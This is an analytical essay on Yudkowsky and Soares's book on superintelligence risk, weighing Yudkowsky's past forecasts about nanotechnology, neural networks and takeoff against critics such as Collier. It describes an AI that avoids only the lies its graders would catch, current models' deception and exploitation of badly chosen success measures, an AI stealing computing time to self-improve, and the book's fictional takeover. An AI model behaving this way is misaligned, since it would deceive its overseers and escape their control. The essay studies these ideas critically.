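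The short form leaves out his hope that superintelligence would arrive first and prevent the disaster. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* cites similar arguments from Kurzweil, Ben Goertzel and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. ("Grey goo" is a mass of tiny machines that consume everything around them to copy themselves.) If nothing intervened, Yudkowsky expected the end to come quickly. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading* (1999), he asks whether nanotechnology will blow up the world and answers "Yes". He expected military versions of the goo about three months after nanotechnology arrived, and thought nobody would ever have a defence against them. Together, the essay and this post make it reasonable to say that he feared destruction by about 2010, as long as one adds that he thought AI might prevent it.

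On a strict reading, Yudkowsky was wrong only about the date, which in the book's terms is a hard call. His easy call, that the machines he had in mind would destroy humanity, is untested because nobody has built them.

That is too generous if it means that the episode has no bearing on his confidence in outcomes. A prediction of what a technology will do cannot fail until the technology exists, however poor the reasoning behind it, and Yudkowsky no longer stands by the opinions he held then. His reasoning also had something in common with the book's. In January 1999 he thought that researchers would naively publish their work and someone would turn the Earth into grey goo. In August he said that he feared deliberately developed weapons, not goo, and he described the US government confiscating the technology, followed by dictatorship or war. He had changed his account of what would happen,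 and even allowed for an outcome short of extinction, but he remained convinced that nanotechnology would lead to catastrophe. It can be sound to feel sure of an outcome without knowing how it will come about, as when predicting that Stockfish will win, but the nanotechnology case shows that this kind of certainty can also seem sound to someone who later gives up the belief.

The comparison with AI has limits. In 1999, Yudkowsky was extrapolating from laboratory demonstrations to a machine that nobody knew how to make. He and Soares are now writing about an industry that already sells capable AI systems and improves them every year. They may still be wrong about what superintelligence would do, but it is more likely to arrive than the machine he predicted in 1999.

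### Whether the distinction came before the failures

Yudkowsky separated the date from the outcome in the 1999 essay, eleven years before his date for nanotechnology passed, so he did not invent the distinction to excuse that failure. He wrote in the essay that civilisation would keep changing until people either created superintelligence or wiped themselves out, and called these two stable states "attractors". He said it "doesn't matter how long it takes", even if it took a billion years, because the world would end up in one state or the other. He then added his "best guess" that the matter would be settled soon.

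At the time, though, he did not draw the practical conclusion he draws now. He kept naming years and planned an institute around a deadline. Horgan's interview and the fire-alarm essay came after 2005, 2008 and 2010 had passed without a superintelligence, though before the end of the range he gave in 2001. He may have learned from experience to stop giving dates, which would be to his credit, but that is not how he learned that dates and outcomes are separate questions.

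The outcome that Yudkowsky thought certain in 1999 also differs from the one in the book. He then presented superintelligence and extinction as alternatives, and hoped for superintelligence. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, he said that AI and nanotechnology were equally destructive as weapons, but "an AI can have a conscience". In the same post, he wondered whether he worried too little about the abuse of AI. His views changed between 2000 and 2003, and he and Soares now argue that a superintelligence would cause extinction, which he once thought it would prevent.

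Yudkowsky reversed his view of what superintelligence would do, a question the book treats as an easy call. He changed his mind because of arguments, not because a predicted deadline had passed, and there was no superintelligence to observe. An outcome is easy to call only for someone with the right theory. People who foresaw flight and the Moon landing had the physics right. Yudkowsky later judged that his 1999 theory of how a superintelligence would behave was wrong, though he had been confident enough in it to start an institute the following year.

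## Neural networks and the claim that AI is grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Soares now base part of their theory of superintelligence on how companies make AI, the subject of the book's second chapter, "Grown, Not Crafted". In *Resources for Chapter 2*, on the book's website, they explain that an AI is code running on a computer but is unlike traditional handcrafted software, so it is a mistake to treat it as just another tool. Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Soares for Persuasion, calls the claim that AI is grown, not crafted, one of the book's key premises, and MIRI, in its 2025 appeal to donors, lists it among the core ideas now entering public discussion. In 2008, however, Yudkowsky gave little sign of expecting neural networks to produce powerful AI.

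### How training sets a network's numbers

The chapter explains gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. In a simplified example, a network has one weight and multiplies its input by that weight. A training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 10. If the weight starts at 3, the network outputs 6, which is off by 4, so the squared error is 16.

Calculus gives the slope of the error, which is how fast the error changes as the weight changes. Here the slope is 2 × 2 × (6 − 10) = −16, so raising the weight lowers the error. The procedure moves the weight in the opposite direction to the slope, by a small fraction of the slope's size. If the fraction is a tenth, the weight goes from 3 to 4.6, the network outputs 9.2, and the error falls to 0.64. The next step takes the weight to 4.92, and after a few more it is very close to 5.

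Companies train large language models by the same procedure, but with billions of weights and an enormous body of text. The model gives a probability to every possible next piece of a sentence. The error is large if the model gave a low probability to the piece that actually came next, and the procedure slightly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. Developers then train the model further to give answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. Engineers write the training procedure and choose the network's layout, so they understand both, but they do not choose the weights. In a March 2026 talk at Harvard, Soares compared the result to an organism (The Tech, 2026).

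### Why its makers cannot read its goals

A developer can print out every weight in a network. In the example above, anyone can see that a weight of 5 means "multiply by five". But in a large network, each weight affects many kinds of answer, and each kind of answer depends on many weights. Researchers have learned to decode some of this, though Neel Nanda, who has supervised much of that work, wrote in 2023 that researchers do not know what deep learning networks do.

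Studying the network's behaviour in training does not settle the matter either, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the small network multiplies each of its two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results. In every training example the two inputs are equal, and the correct answer is five times either one. Any two weights that add up to 5 then give perfect answers, such as 5 and 0, 2 and 3, or 100 and −95. Training stops once the network reaches such a pair, because there is no error left to reduce. Which pair it reaches depends on the random numbers it started with. If someone later enters 1 and 0, the three pairs give 5, 2 and 100.

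Something similar could happen with goals. One assistant might avoid lying, while another might avoid only the lies that its graders would catch. They would get the same marks in training but behave differently once nobody could check their answers. A developer who can't read the weights has no direct way to tell which one they have made.

In Collier's summary, the authors use all this as evidence that AIs will have alien values that people can't predict or control, since whoever grows an AI can't put ethics into it by hand. Elsewhere in the book they write that gradient descent makes an AI more and more "the sort of thing that plots and plans". One reviewer objected that words such as "grown" and "wants" make AI seem more alive than it is, and asked whether a system does anything if people leave it alone. The objection has some force as a complaint about vocabulary, but the argument depends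 only on a system continuing to work towards some result once a person has started it.

Even if nobody knows an AI's goals, it doesn't follow that they will be alien. In the example with two inputs, a developer could add training examples in which the inputs differ, and then only one pair of weights would fit. More varied training might determine an assistant's goals in the same way, or at least rule out the worst ones. Its success would depend on whether developers can simulate the situations that matter before a system faces them in real use.

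### What Yudkowsky wrote before deep learning succeeded

At 19, Yudkowsky contrasted the two main approaches to AI in *Classical AI vs. connectionism* (1998), a reply on a mailing list. One was classical AI, also called symbolic AI, and the other was connectionism, which includes neural networks. Connectionists held that nobody can program intelligence explicitly. His correspondent had hoped that memory, analogy and imagination would emerge from artificial networks, which were still very simple.

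He returned to the subject ten years later in "Logical or Connectionist AI?". MinibearRex (2012), a LessWrong user, dates it to 17 November 2008 in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* and summarizes its argument that the two approaches were only two designs out of many, though people portrayed them as the two sides of a grand dichotomy. Yudkowsky's example was a robot controlled by a network of about twenty artificial neurons. Its builders had modelled the network closely on biology, had a name and an equation for each neuron, and knew how it worked.

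He criticised both camps in the post. He wrote that the usual symbolic AI systems would not yield general intelligence "even if you run them on a computer the size of ...", and that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years. He said the networks' failure did not by itself justify any particular conclusion, but that people should stop presenting them as a revolutionary new idea. He was ruder in other posts from this period, writing that he was "no fan of neurons" and that a typical artificial network resembled a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim.

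LessWrong users have argued about how to read these passages. Yudkowsky's defenders say that he was attacking the bad argument that a network must become intelligent because it shares some feature with the brain, and that he never denied that networks could work. His critics ask whether someone who expected networks to succeed would have written this way. The critics have the better case. Each sentence is compatible with high hopes for neural networks, but together they read much more like the work of someone who expected little from them. One defender suggested that if Yudkowsky had seen the potential of modern networks, he would have kept quiet to avoid drawing attention to a dangerous method. A critic replied that he could then have published a coded version of his prediction and revealed the key later. Without such a record, he can't get credit for a secret forecast.

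Yudkowsky's low opinion of neural networks was common in 2008. According to one commenter who followed the field, the best evidence a leading laboratory could offer for them then was a contest in recognising handwritten digits, and AlexNet's breakthrough came four years later. The same commenter says DeepMind's Shane Legg was almost the only person who judged the prospects and timing of deep learning correctly. Yudkowsky therefore did little worse than most informed people, but worse than Legg.

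Yudkowsky's comments on the comparison with brains are harder to defend. Some people thought that networks might show human-like abilities once they approached the size of a brain, and concluded that the field mainly needed faster computers. Yudkowsky ridiculed the analogy behind this view. Its supporters were often wrong about details, and today's networks owe little to biology, but they turned out to be largely right to expect AI to come from more computing power.

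Yudkowsky did much better on safety. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published in 2008, he wrote that neural networks are opaque, that this is hard to change, and that their developers had not been thinking about long-term safety. He described a "nightmare scenario" in which powerful, publicly available techniques could be combined into a dangerous AI but could not be used to build a safe one without redoing three decades of work. He gave this scenario no probability, so it was a warning and not quite a forecast. But it is close to what he and Soares now believe has happened, and the chapter came out four years before deep learning took off.

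### The "massive kluge" and AlphaGo

At a 2013 strategy meeting with Karnofsky, MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, said that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms" (a kluge is a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to work). The remark, recorded in Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), seems to show that MIRI foresaw the importance of machine learning, but it was Muehlhauser's forecast, not Yudkowsky's. Muehlhauser also said that Yudkowsky's expectations were more concentrated on certain developments than his own, which is another reason not to treat their forecasts as one.

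The prediction was right about machine learning and less accurate about the kluge, since a leading language model has one large network at its core rather than a collection of narrow programs. Muehlhauser's main point was that people who cared about safety from the start would build something very different, as engineers do when they write autopilot software.

At the meeting, Yudkowsky discussed how far a safe AI could rely on learned parts. Dario Amodei asked him to imagine that Google was selling a vision system trained like a neural network. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to put it inside a safe AI if people understood the learning algorithm and the system only formed beliefs about the world. Components that learned how to act made him more nervous, especially if they could also modify the AI. He thought engineers could add learned parts to a safe design, but probably could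 not take a finished AI built for performance and make it safe afterwards. Companies now take roughly the second approach, building AI for performance first and then trying to make it safe.

He also gave an early version of an argument that he and Soares use in the book. He said that a system that succeeds 10,000 times in simulation may fail in the real world, because the real world isn't another sample from the same set of conditions. His example of people and high-fructose corn syrup is much like the book's example of sucralose. So by 2013 he had an argument about systems shaped by trial and selection, although he hoped that a safe AI would not consist mainly of parts made that way.

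Three years later, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. It combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. In *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* (2016), a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter wrote that Yudkowsky "was probably wrong to bet against" neural networks and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach. Another described MIRI as betting on an unpopular approach that might prove easier or better than the mainstream one. To this commenter, that outcome looked "increasingly unlikely but still not impossible".

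A commenter suggested that MIRI could study the strengths and weaknesses of modern networks and predict which parts of the safety problem those networks would make easier or harder. Someone replied that MIRI had built its reputation among mathematicians and decision theorists, so researchers who worked on networks might not listen. Another objected that calling MIRI's choice a mistake was hindsight bias, because its approach had been reasonable given what people knew at the time. That is a fair defence of the choice in 2008, but it was weaker by 2016 because the evidence had changed and MIRI's own supporters were pointing this out.

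### The admission and the disputed Facebook exchange

Yudkowsky has since admitted that he was wrong. Collier writes in her review that he was sceptical of neural networks for years and gives him credit for the admission, but she does not say where he made it. A LessWrong commenter who shared his earlier view says that they were both wrong about the timing, and that this is the mistake Yudkowsky has admitted. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky always thought that networks could work eventually, and that it would be bad if they did because they would be unsafe.

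Yudkowsky's view changed gradually. In a 2021 written discussion, he called the success of large language models some evidence for Amodei's view of AI progress, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction. He was not yet convinced that enlarging the same design to 300 trillion weights and training it on ten trillion samples would be enough to reach human-level performance. When the researcher Richard Ngo asked whether he had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI arrived, Yudkowsky could not think of anything in particular and said that he could not normally know such things from his model of the future. By his 2023 TED talk, he thought deep learning was close to producing AGI.

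In comments under MIRI's 2025 appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic made the harsher accusation that in about 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky was still claiming that symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to AGI. If true, this would have been a serious misjudgement by then and would have contradicted his 2008 post. Another user said the accusation was made up and quoted the line about a computer the size of the moon.

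The critic stood by the claim, saying that the exchange took place in a Facebook group and that Yudkowsky had denied deep learning was the "royal road" to AGI. Elsewhere on the forum, the same critic dated the exchange to around 2017. Someone asked for the original post. Another participant pointed out that a person can doubt deep learning without favouring symbolic AI, because there are many other methods, such as evolutionary methods and probabilistic programming.

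On 18 January 2026 the critic added corrections to these comments after finding some of the old Facebook discussions. The comments had got important details wrong about exchanges with Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, between about 2016 and 2018. The critic asked readers to treat the recollections as "unreliable memory" and withdrew the accusation, crossing out the claim about symbolic AI in one thread. The 2021 discussion independently supports the milder claim that Yudkowsky doubted for years that deep learning alone would reach AGI.

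The critic also complained of finding no public explanation of when or why Yudkowsky changed his mind, and the correction does not affect that complaint. Admitting that he misjudged neural networks shows that he can notice an error. Readers could judge much better how far to trust his present view of the same technology if they knew what he had expected to see and which result changed his mind.

### Collier's objection

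Collier argues that the authors have changed the technology in their story without changing the ending. Her argument has four steps:

1. In about 2006, Yudkowsky assumed that people would craft an AI by hand. He still concluded that it would end up with values nobody intended, because its values would suddenly shift as it rapidly improved itself into a superintelligence.
2. The AI that companies actually make is grown, and in chapter 2 the authors use this as evidence that its values will be alien.
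3. They still believe the older argument, or at least Soares did in 2022.
4. If the older argument is sound, then how people built the earlier, weaker system doesn't matter. The danger comes from superintelligence itself.

She concludes that the authors' argument can't rest on AI being grown, and asks why they spend so much of the book on it. She expects them to answer that the essential dynamics of superintelligence don't depend on any particular design, but thinks this only makes the emphasis on current systems stranger.

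She also argues that if how companies train AI does matter, some facts weaken the authors' case. Developers train the most capable systems on text written by people, which contains human values and ways of thinking. When chatbots have misbehaved, their apparent motives have usually been familiar. The authors' example of an AI growing into an alien shape is "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that flew into a jealous rage after failing to break up a journalist's marriage, but Collier doesn't find jealousy alien. She adds that developers have since made such open hostility extremely rare, even though ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when she wrote.

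Collier agrees that the methods that curbed Sydney's bad behaviour may not work on much more capable systems. She objects that the authors use the failures of present systems as evidence of future danger without mentioning that developers have found remedies. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking raised a similar point with Soares, asking why the apparent helpfulness of ChatGPT and Claude should not give people hope. Soares answered with the book's comparison with human evolution. The comparison gives a reason to doubt that good behaviour will last, but it does not show how much doubt is appropriate.

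### The replies

A MIRI employee, speaking personally and not for Yudkowsky or Soares, replied that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning was never decisive. According to the employee, Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build AGI. Some of his guesses turned out wrong, but he had always said that such things were hard to predict, like Stockfish's moves. In the employee's view, the important questions were how capable a system was and how precisely its makers could specify its goals.

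"Agnostic" is a little generous as a description of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, but his old arguments for danger do not depend on symbolic AI. The reply is harder to reconcile with the book's central sentence, which makes the method part of the claim by specifying an AI built with anything like current techniques. If the method were irrelevant, the authors would need to mention it only to allow for some future way of building AI that nobody has thought of.

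Another defender answered Collier by separating two problems. The older one is to keep an AI's goals the same while it learns to think better or redesigns itself. MIRI hoped to solve this through careful design, and for a while it worked on designs of its own. Deep learning adds the problem of getting the right goals into the AI in the first place, because developers now choose a training procedure, which produces the goals. The older problem remains, and failure at either is enough for disaster. The defender said the older problem can arise whenever an AI reflects on its own thinking, as people routinely do, and does not require the explosive self-improvement that Collier had assumed.

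This answers the logical part of Collier's objection. Even if one premise already supports a conclusion, a second can make it more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that developers have a 30% chance of keeping an AI's goals stable. If they craft the AI, they have an 80% chance of giving it the right goals to begin with, so their overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. If they grow it, the second chance falls to 10% and the overall chance to 3%. They will probably fail either way, but they are only one-eighth as likely to succeed if they grow the AI.

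Collier would be right if the chance of keeping the goals stable were very low. If it were only 1%, even a perfectly crafted AI would fail 99 times in 100, and the fact that AI is grown instead could make almost no difference to anyone's fear of extinction. The more certain someone already was that a crafted AI would lead to disaster, the less the facts in chapter 2 can add to their fear.

Yudkowsky regarded a crafted AI as better news than a grown one before he knew which kind the world would get, which suggests that the authors' defenders did not invent the second problem after the event. In the 2008 chapter he treated opaque methods as a nightmare, and in 2013 he said he would be much gloomier about adding safety to an AI that someone had already assembled. One defender also recalled him saying that deep learning had made him slightly more hopeful because models write out some of their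 reasoning, but much less hopeful because their workings are inscrutable. The defender could not find the statement.

Another forum user objected that even if a very capable AI of any kind would be hard to make safe, it wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, since it might bargain with people or behave like a tool. The user argued that MIRI needs facts about how real systems work to rule out those possibilities, which makes its past mistakes about those systems relevant. The MIRI employee saw no conflict with the book's position, and added that current AI systems already show behaviour MIRI had predicted, such as deception and the exploitation of badly chosen measures of success. If so, that is some evidence for MIRI's account of training, but it also means that facts about current systems are relevant, as Collier says they should be.

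### What the supplement adds

According to *Resources for Chapter 2*, the printed chapter explains how people grow AIs, how gradient descent works and how different from humans the resulting AIs could be. Its online pages discuss other questions about how modern AI works.

The MIRI employee said that the supplement to chapters 2, 3 and 4 had exhaustively answered Collier's point about human text before she made it. The employee thought the printed book addressed the point too, and that Collier had missed this. One possible answer is that predicting what people write does not require sharing their motives. A fraud investigator may become very good at predicting a swindler's next email without wanting to swindle anyone. But the investigator had motives before she studied swindlers, whereas a language model gets whatever motives it has from training, so the comparison doesn't settle what training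 on human text produces.

The supplement also gives more space to the older problem of stable goals, according to the defender who separated it from the newer one. In the printed book, the authors mostly explain the older problem by analogy. Readers who don't visit the website will therefore see an argument based mostly on how companies train AI. Like Collier, they may well be puzzled that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion before anyone trained AI this way on a large scale.

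At least one objection seems to have no answer in the resources for chapter 4. In that chapter, the authors rely on a comparison with evolution, which did not give humans the goals it selected for. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, compared training to selective breeding instead. He thought that if intelligent, friendly people carefully bred humans for friendliness and kept checking the results, the process might not break down until it had produced minds far beyond today's. A LessWrong user looked for a response in the resources and did not find one.

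## Takeoff and the intelligence explosion

In 2008 Yudkowsky theorized that the first dangerous AI would become dangerous through an intelligence explosion, though he did not claim to know what kind of program it would be. He defended this theory at length against Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in blog posts they exchanged late that year. MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

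### What Yudkowsky claimed in 2008

On 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that AI development would probably bring "a fast, local increase in capability" at some point. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades. He expected the AI to end up far smarter than anything else around, and said it could soon produce technology that would take humans decades, probably including nanotechnology. By "local" he meant inside one AI project rather than across the whole economy. He said most critics objected to the speed, whereas Hanson objected to the locality.

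His main reason was an unprecedented feedback loop. Natural selection produced human brains, and those brains produced science, but scientists cannot use their discoveries to rewrite the basic workings of their own brains, as an AI might. If someone asks an AI for a better way to store memories and it finds one, it can store its own memories that way and be better prepared for the next problem.

He also argued that better minds had not become harder to build as evolution went along. Human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and evolution did not need ten times as long for each step towards them. He saw nothing special about the human level that would stop progress there. He therefore expected a self-improving AI to "either flatline or FOOM". It would improve at a gentle, human pace only if its returns diminished at exactly the right rate,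 which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

Hanson's counterexample was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that his team use computers to build tools for making better tools, and in 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If tools that improve tools could carry a small group far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's team should have had a good chance, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. He thought minds and cities both work well because evolution or people got a great many details right. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had not done enough to improve the process that produced them.

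On 10 December Hanson complained that the theory had little support. As he understood it, an AI would double its power about sixty times in roughly a week, far faster than AI researchers or growth economists would expect. Yudkowsky answered that this did not sound right. He expected people to spend some years pushing the AI to a critical point, after which its ability would grow a hundredfold to a millionfold before it had nanotechnology.

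The next day he listed his positions in *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He still thought the increase would probably be fast, but wrote that the core argument did not require it to happen within a week and would still hold if the FOOM took two years. Hanson commented that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

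People now call a two-year takeoff slow. By that usage, Yudkowsky predicted a fast takeoff in 2008 but said that his argument would also hold for a slow one, provided that one project stayed well ahead of the rest.

### Gains that die out and gains that grow

Yudkowsky set out the theory more carefully in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). He borrowed the quantity *k* from nuclear physics. For an AI, *k* measures how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. For example, programmers might raise an AI's ability by 10 points on an imaginary scale, and the AI would then use each gain to find the next.

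| Further gain from each point gained (*k*) | First four gains | Total after 25 gains | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 | 93 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3 | 983 | No limit |

The difference between 0.9 and 1.1 has little effect at first. After four gains the totals are about 34 and 46, and someone watching might not guess that one process is slowing toward a stop while the other is accelerating.

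The table doesn't show how long the gains take. With *k* at 1.1, the 25 gains take 25 days if the AI needs a day for each, and 25 years if it needs a year. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, but a small share of these were released late, so the reaction doubled only every two minutes and Fermi could calmly shut it down after 28 minutes. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce that average on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

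For an AI, waiting for a new chip factory is like waiting for the late neutrons. Yudkowsky expected it to look for quicker gains, such as rewriting its code or renting or stealing time on other people's computers. He noted that an investment returning 0.1% an hour is far better than one that multiplies money by 100 in a year, if the investor can keep reinvesting. Over a year, the hourly investment multiplies the money by more than 6,000.

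He described three possible futures. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is well below 1. People could build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of such AIs would achieve little more than one, because the easy discoveries are gone. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up the whole economy without any single system mattering much. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the gains come quickly. The AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made proteins by email and uses them to build nanotechnology.

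Yudkowsky thought the explosion most likely, but he was less definite about its speed than in 2008. He wrote that an AI might spend "months or years, or days or seconds" improving itself before it qualified as a superintelligence. He still thought a self-improving AI would either get stuck without outside help or break through, with few outcomes in between.

That idea does not follow from the mathematics he used to explain it. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond, so that growth is proportional to what one already has. A reader pointed out that this equation allows any rate of growth. At 5% a year the AI's ability doubles every 14 years, and at 5% a day it doubles every two weeks.

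Yudkowsky's better argument was that human affairs occupy a tiny band of the possible speeds, so an AI's pace will probably fall outside it. Another reader answered that AI starts out at a human pace rather than a random one, because people do all the work of improving it until it is very capable, and it depends on them for parts for some time afterwards. This is a good description of AI development so far, but it is much less useful for predicting what happens once AI can do most of the work.

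### The village idiot and Einstein

People tend to picture intelligence as a scale from the village idiot to Einstein. In a note to the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky suggested a longer scale that runs from a rock through bacteria, spiders, lizards, mice and chimpanzees to humans. On that scale, all humans sit close together near the top. AI that seemed stuck below the village idiot was moving up steadily, and it would have only a short way to go from the village idiot to Einstein.

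Collier writes that Yudkowsky expected AI to spend almost no time in that gap, but that it has spent plenty of time there. Using rough dates, one LessWrong user argued that if the language model GPT-2 (2019) was about as intelligent as a chimpanzee and GPT-4 (2023) was somewhat above the village idiot, then AI crossed the larger gap in four years. By that reasoning, it should have crossed the smaller gap within about another year, but the user thought a crossing that fast very unlikely.

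Yudkowsky has since said in a forum discussion that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparently a village idiot to apparently Einstein. This is one of the few parts of the theory that events have tested. The word "apparently" is fair, because an AI can be far better than Einstein at some tasks and worse than a child at others, so it has no single place on the scale. But that unevenness doesn't excuse the prediction, which relied on a scale that gives each mind roughly one level.

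The mistake shows that AI can take years to pass through the human range while people study, sell and argue about it. That makes Yudkowsky's 2008 figure of weeks or hours less believable for the whole passage, though the last part could still be quick. The mistake does not show that *k* is below 1, because people were doing most of the improving during those years and AI was not yet running the loop he had in mind.

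In 2013 Yudkowsky treated predicting protein structure as something an AI would manage near the end of an intelligence explosion, and as a sign that nanotechnology was approaching. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem for single proteins in 2020. It was a specialised program that people had built, and it did not improve itself.

### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a version of its Go program trained without any human games. Given only the rules, it played against itself for three days and then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

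Yudkowsky argued that this counted heavily against Hanson. AlphaGo Zero got better by doing without the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries. Hanson had expected AI to need many components from many companies, yet one laboratory had pulled far ahead with a fairly simple program. Yudkowsky was also struck that, within about two years and without redesigning themselves, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a top professional to being so strong that their makers lost interest in competing with humans. He admitted that he had not foreseen this and had lost money betting against it. He took his loss as a sign that the truth was even further from Hanson's view than his own position was.

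Hanson did not change his view. Go has fixed rules, hides nothing from the players and allows a program to play unlimited practice games. He thought that a general intelligence would need a great many tools, and that one excellent tool for a narrow class of problems was little evidence of how many others people would still have to build. Paul Christiano argued that few companies had much to gain from playing Go, so large improvements were still available to the first laboratory that tried hard, but in a field where many companies compete for large profits, someone will usually have made the smaller improvements already.

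AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a program can pass quickly through the human range in one activity, but much weaker evidence about general intelligence. Later developments partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Large language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so accumulated human knowledge turned out to matter a great deal. But the same basic method works for law, chemistry and computer programming, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of a few general ideas than to Hanson's picture of countless separate tools.

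### The Olympiad bet

Christiano later became the main opponent of Yudkowsky's view of takeoff. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander writes that the process Yudkowsky had in mind could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy over some years before anyone had a superintelligence.

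Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed even about the word "slow". Christiano had argued that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner, because people will have powerful AI for some time before they have superintelligence. Yudkowsky (2021) called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from the present, and the two sides have no shared date for superintelligence to count back from. Their predictions do differ, however, since Christiano's would be wrong if superintelligence arrived while the world economy was still growing at its usual few per cent a year.

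That test may be a long way off, so Christiano and Yudkowsky chose a nearer one, the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best school students attempt six very hard problems. In late 2021 Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI could win a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported that their AIs had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold-medal score.

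Yudkowsky therefore won by a modest amount. Under the logarithmic rule, his lead is at least the logarithm of 16/8, or about 0.7. If no AI had managed it, Christiano would have led by at least the logarithm of 92/84, or about 0.09, because both thought failure likely. The result is some evidence that AI progress brings more surprises than Christiano expected. It provides little evidence about an intelligence explosion, since human researchers built the medal-winning systems, which did not go on to redesign themselves.

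### What the book keeps

Collier says the authors give fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and barely introduce the idea, let alone defend it. But fast takeoff plays a large part in the fictional takeover in chapters 7 to 9, which also includes the tiny molecular machines from Yudkowsky's early writing. A reader could therefore encounter fast takeoff mainly as an event in a story that the authors present as only an example.

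In chapters 10 and 11, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they expect current safety plans to fail. "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test," they write. Engineers usually learn from disasters by examining the wreck and building the next aeroplane differently, but if a superintelligence with the wrong goals kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from it.

The old theory may also have influenced the book's policy. The authors want to ban owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, although companies use tens of thousands to train a leading model. Collier attributes this strict limit to their belief that a shortage of hardware will hardly hold back an AI that can rewrite its own code. Yudkowsky believed something like that in 2008, when he suspected that a well-designed mind as capable as a human could run on an ordinary desktop computer,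 perhaps even one from 1996. But one can support a low limit without expecting an intelligence explosion. If human researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with fewer chips, a limit that is safe this year may be too high in ten years.

### Whether the argument needs a fast takeoff

Collier objects that the authors rely on a fast takeoff without arguing for one. If AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, people will get more than one try, because they can learn from each system before they build the next. She points out that AI has improved along predictable curves as companies used more computing power and data. Even *AI 2027*, whose views she calls relatively extreme, predicts several competing AIs that grow more capable and more power-seeking over some years, which gives people many chances to catch them.

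Yudkowsky told Clara Collier, in response to an earlier version of her review, that he did not believe his arguments depended on a fast takeoff. She disagreed and kept the claim that they did. The forum essay *Contra Collier on IABIED* then criticized her, while agreeing that details matter. In a forum reply to her critics, Collier conceded that she had been careless with her terms. She said she had considered several versions of the objection and chosen the most extreme one, about FOOM, which she now thought was inaccurate. She still held that the book's story makes sense only if there is a radical break between the first AGI and the systems before it.

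Her revised objection is better, because a break and a fast takeoff are different things. An AI could improve smoothly from chimpanzee level to far beyond human level in a week, which would be a fast takeoff without a break. A slow takeoff could also have a break in the middle, if AI stayed much the same for five years, then gained one ability that changed how it behaves, and took another five years to become a superintelligence.

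Yudkowsky had also made his reply before, saying in 2008 that a two-year FOOM would be enough. In a 2022 discussion with Christiano, Soares said that self-improvement was not central to their disagreement and might not matter until after the most dangerous period. He expected AI to cross some other threshold, like the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. He added that he or Yudkowsky had probably mixed up the two kinds of threshold in the past, and apologised. So by three years before the book came out, MIRI's leaders had moved away from the intelligence explosion as the core of the argument.

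Two of the book's claims do not depend on a fast takeoff. The first is that training gives an AI goals its makers did not intend. A badly trained system has the wrong goals whether the next one arrives in a week or in ten years. The second is that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, even slowly, if it pursues its own goals and people have come to depend on it.

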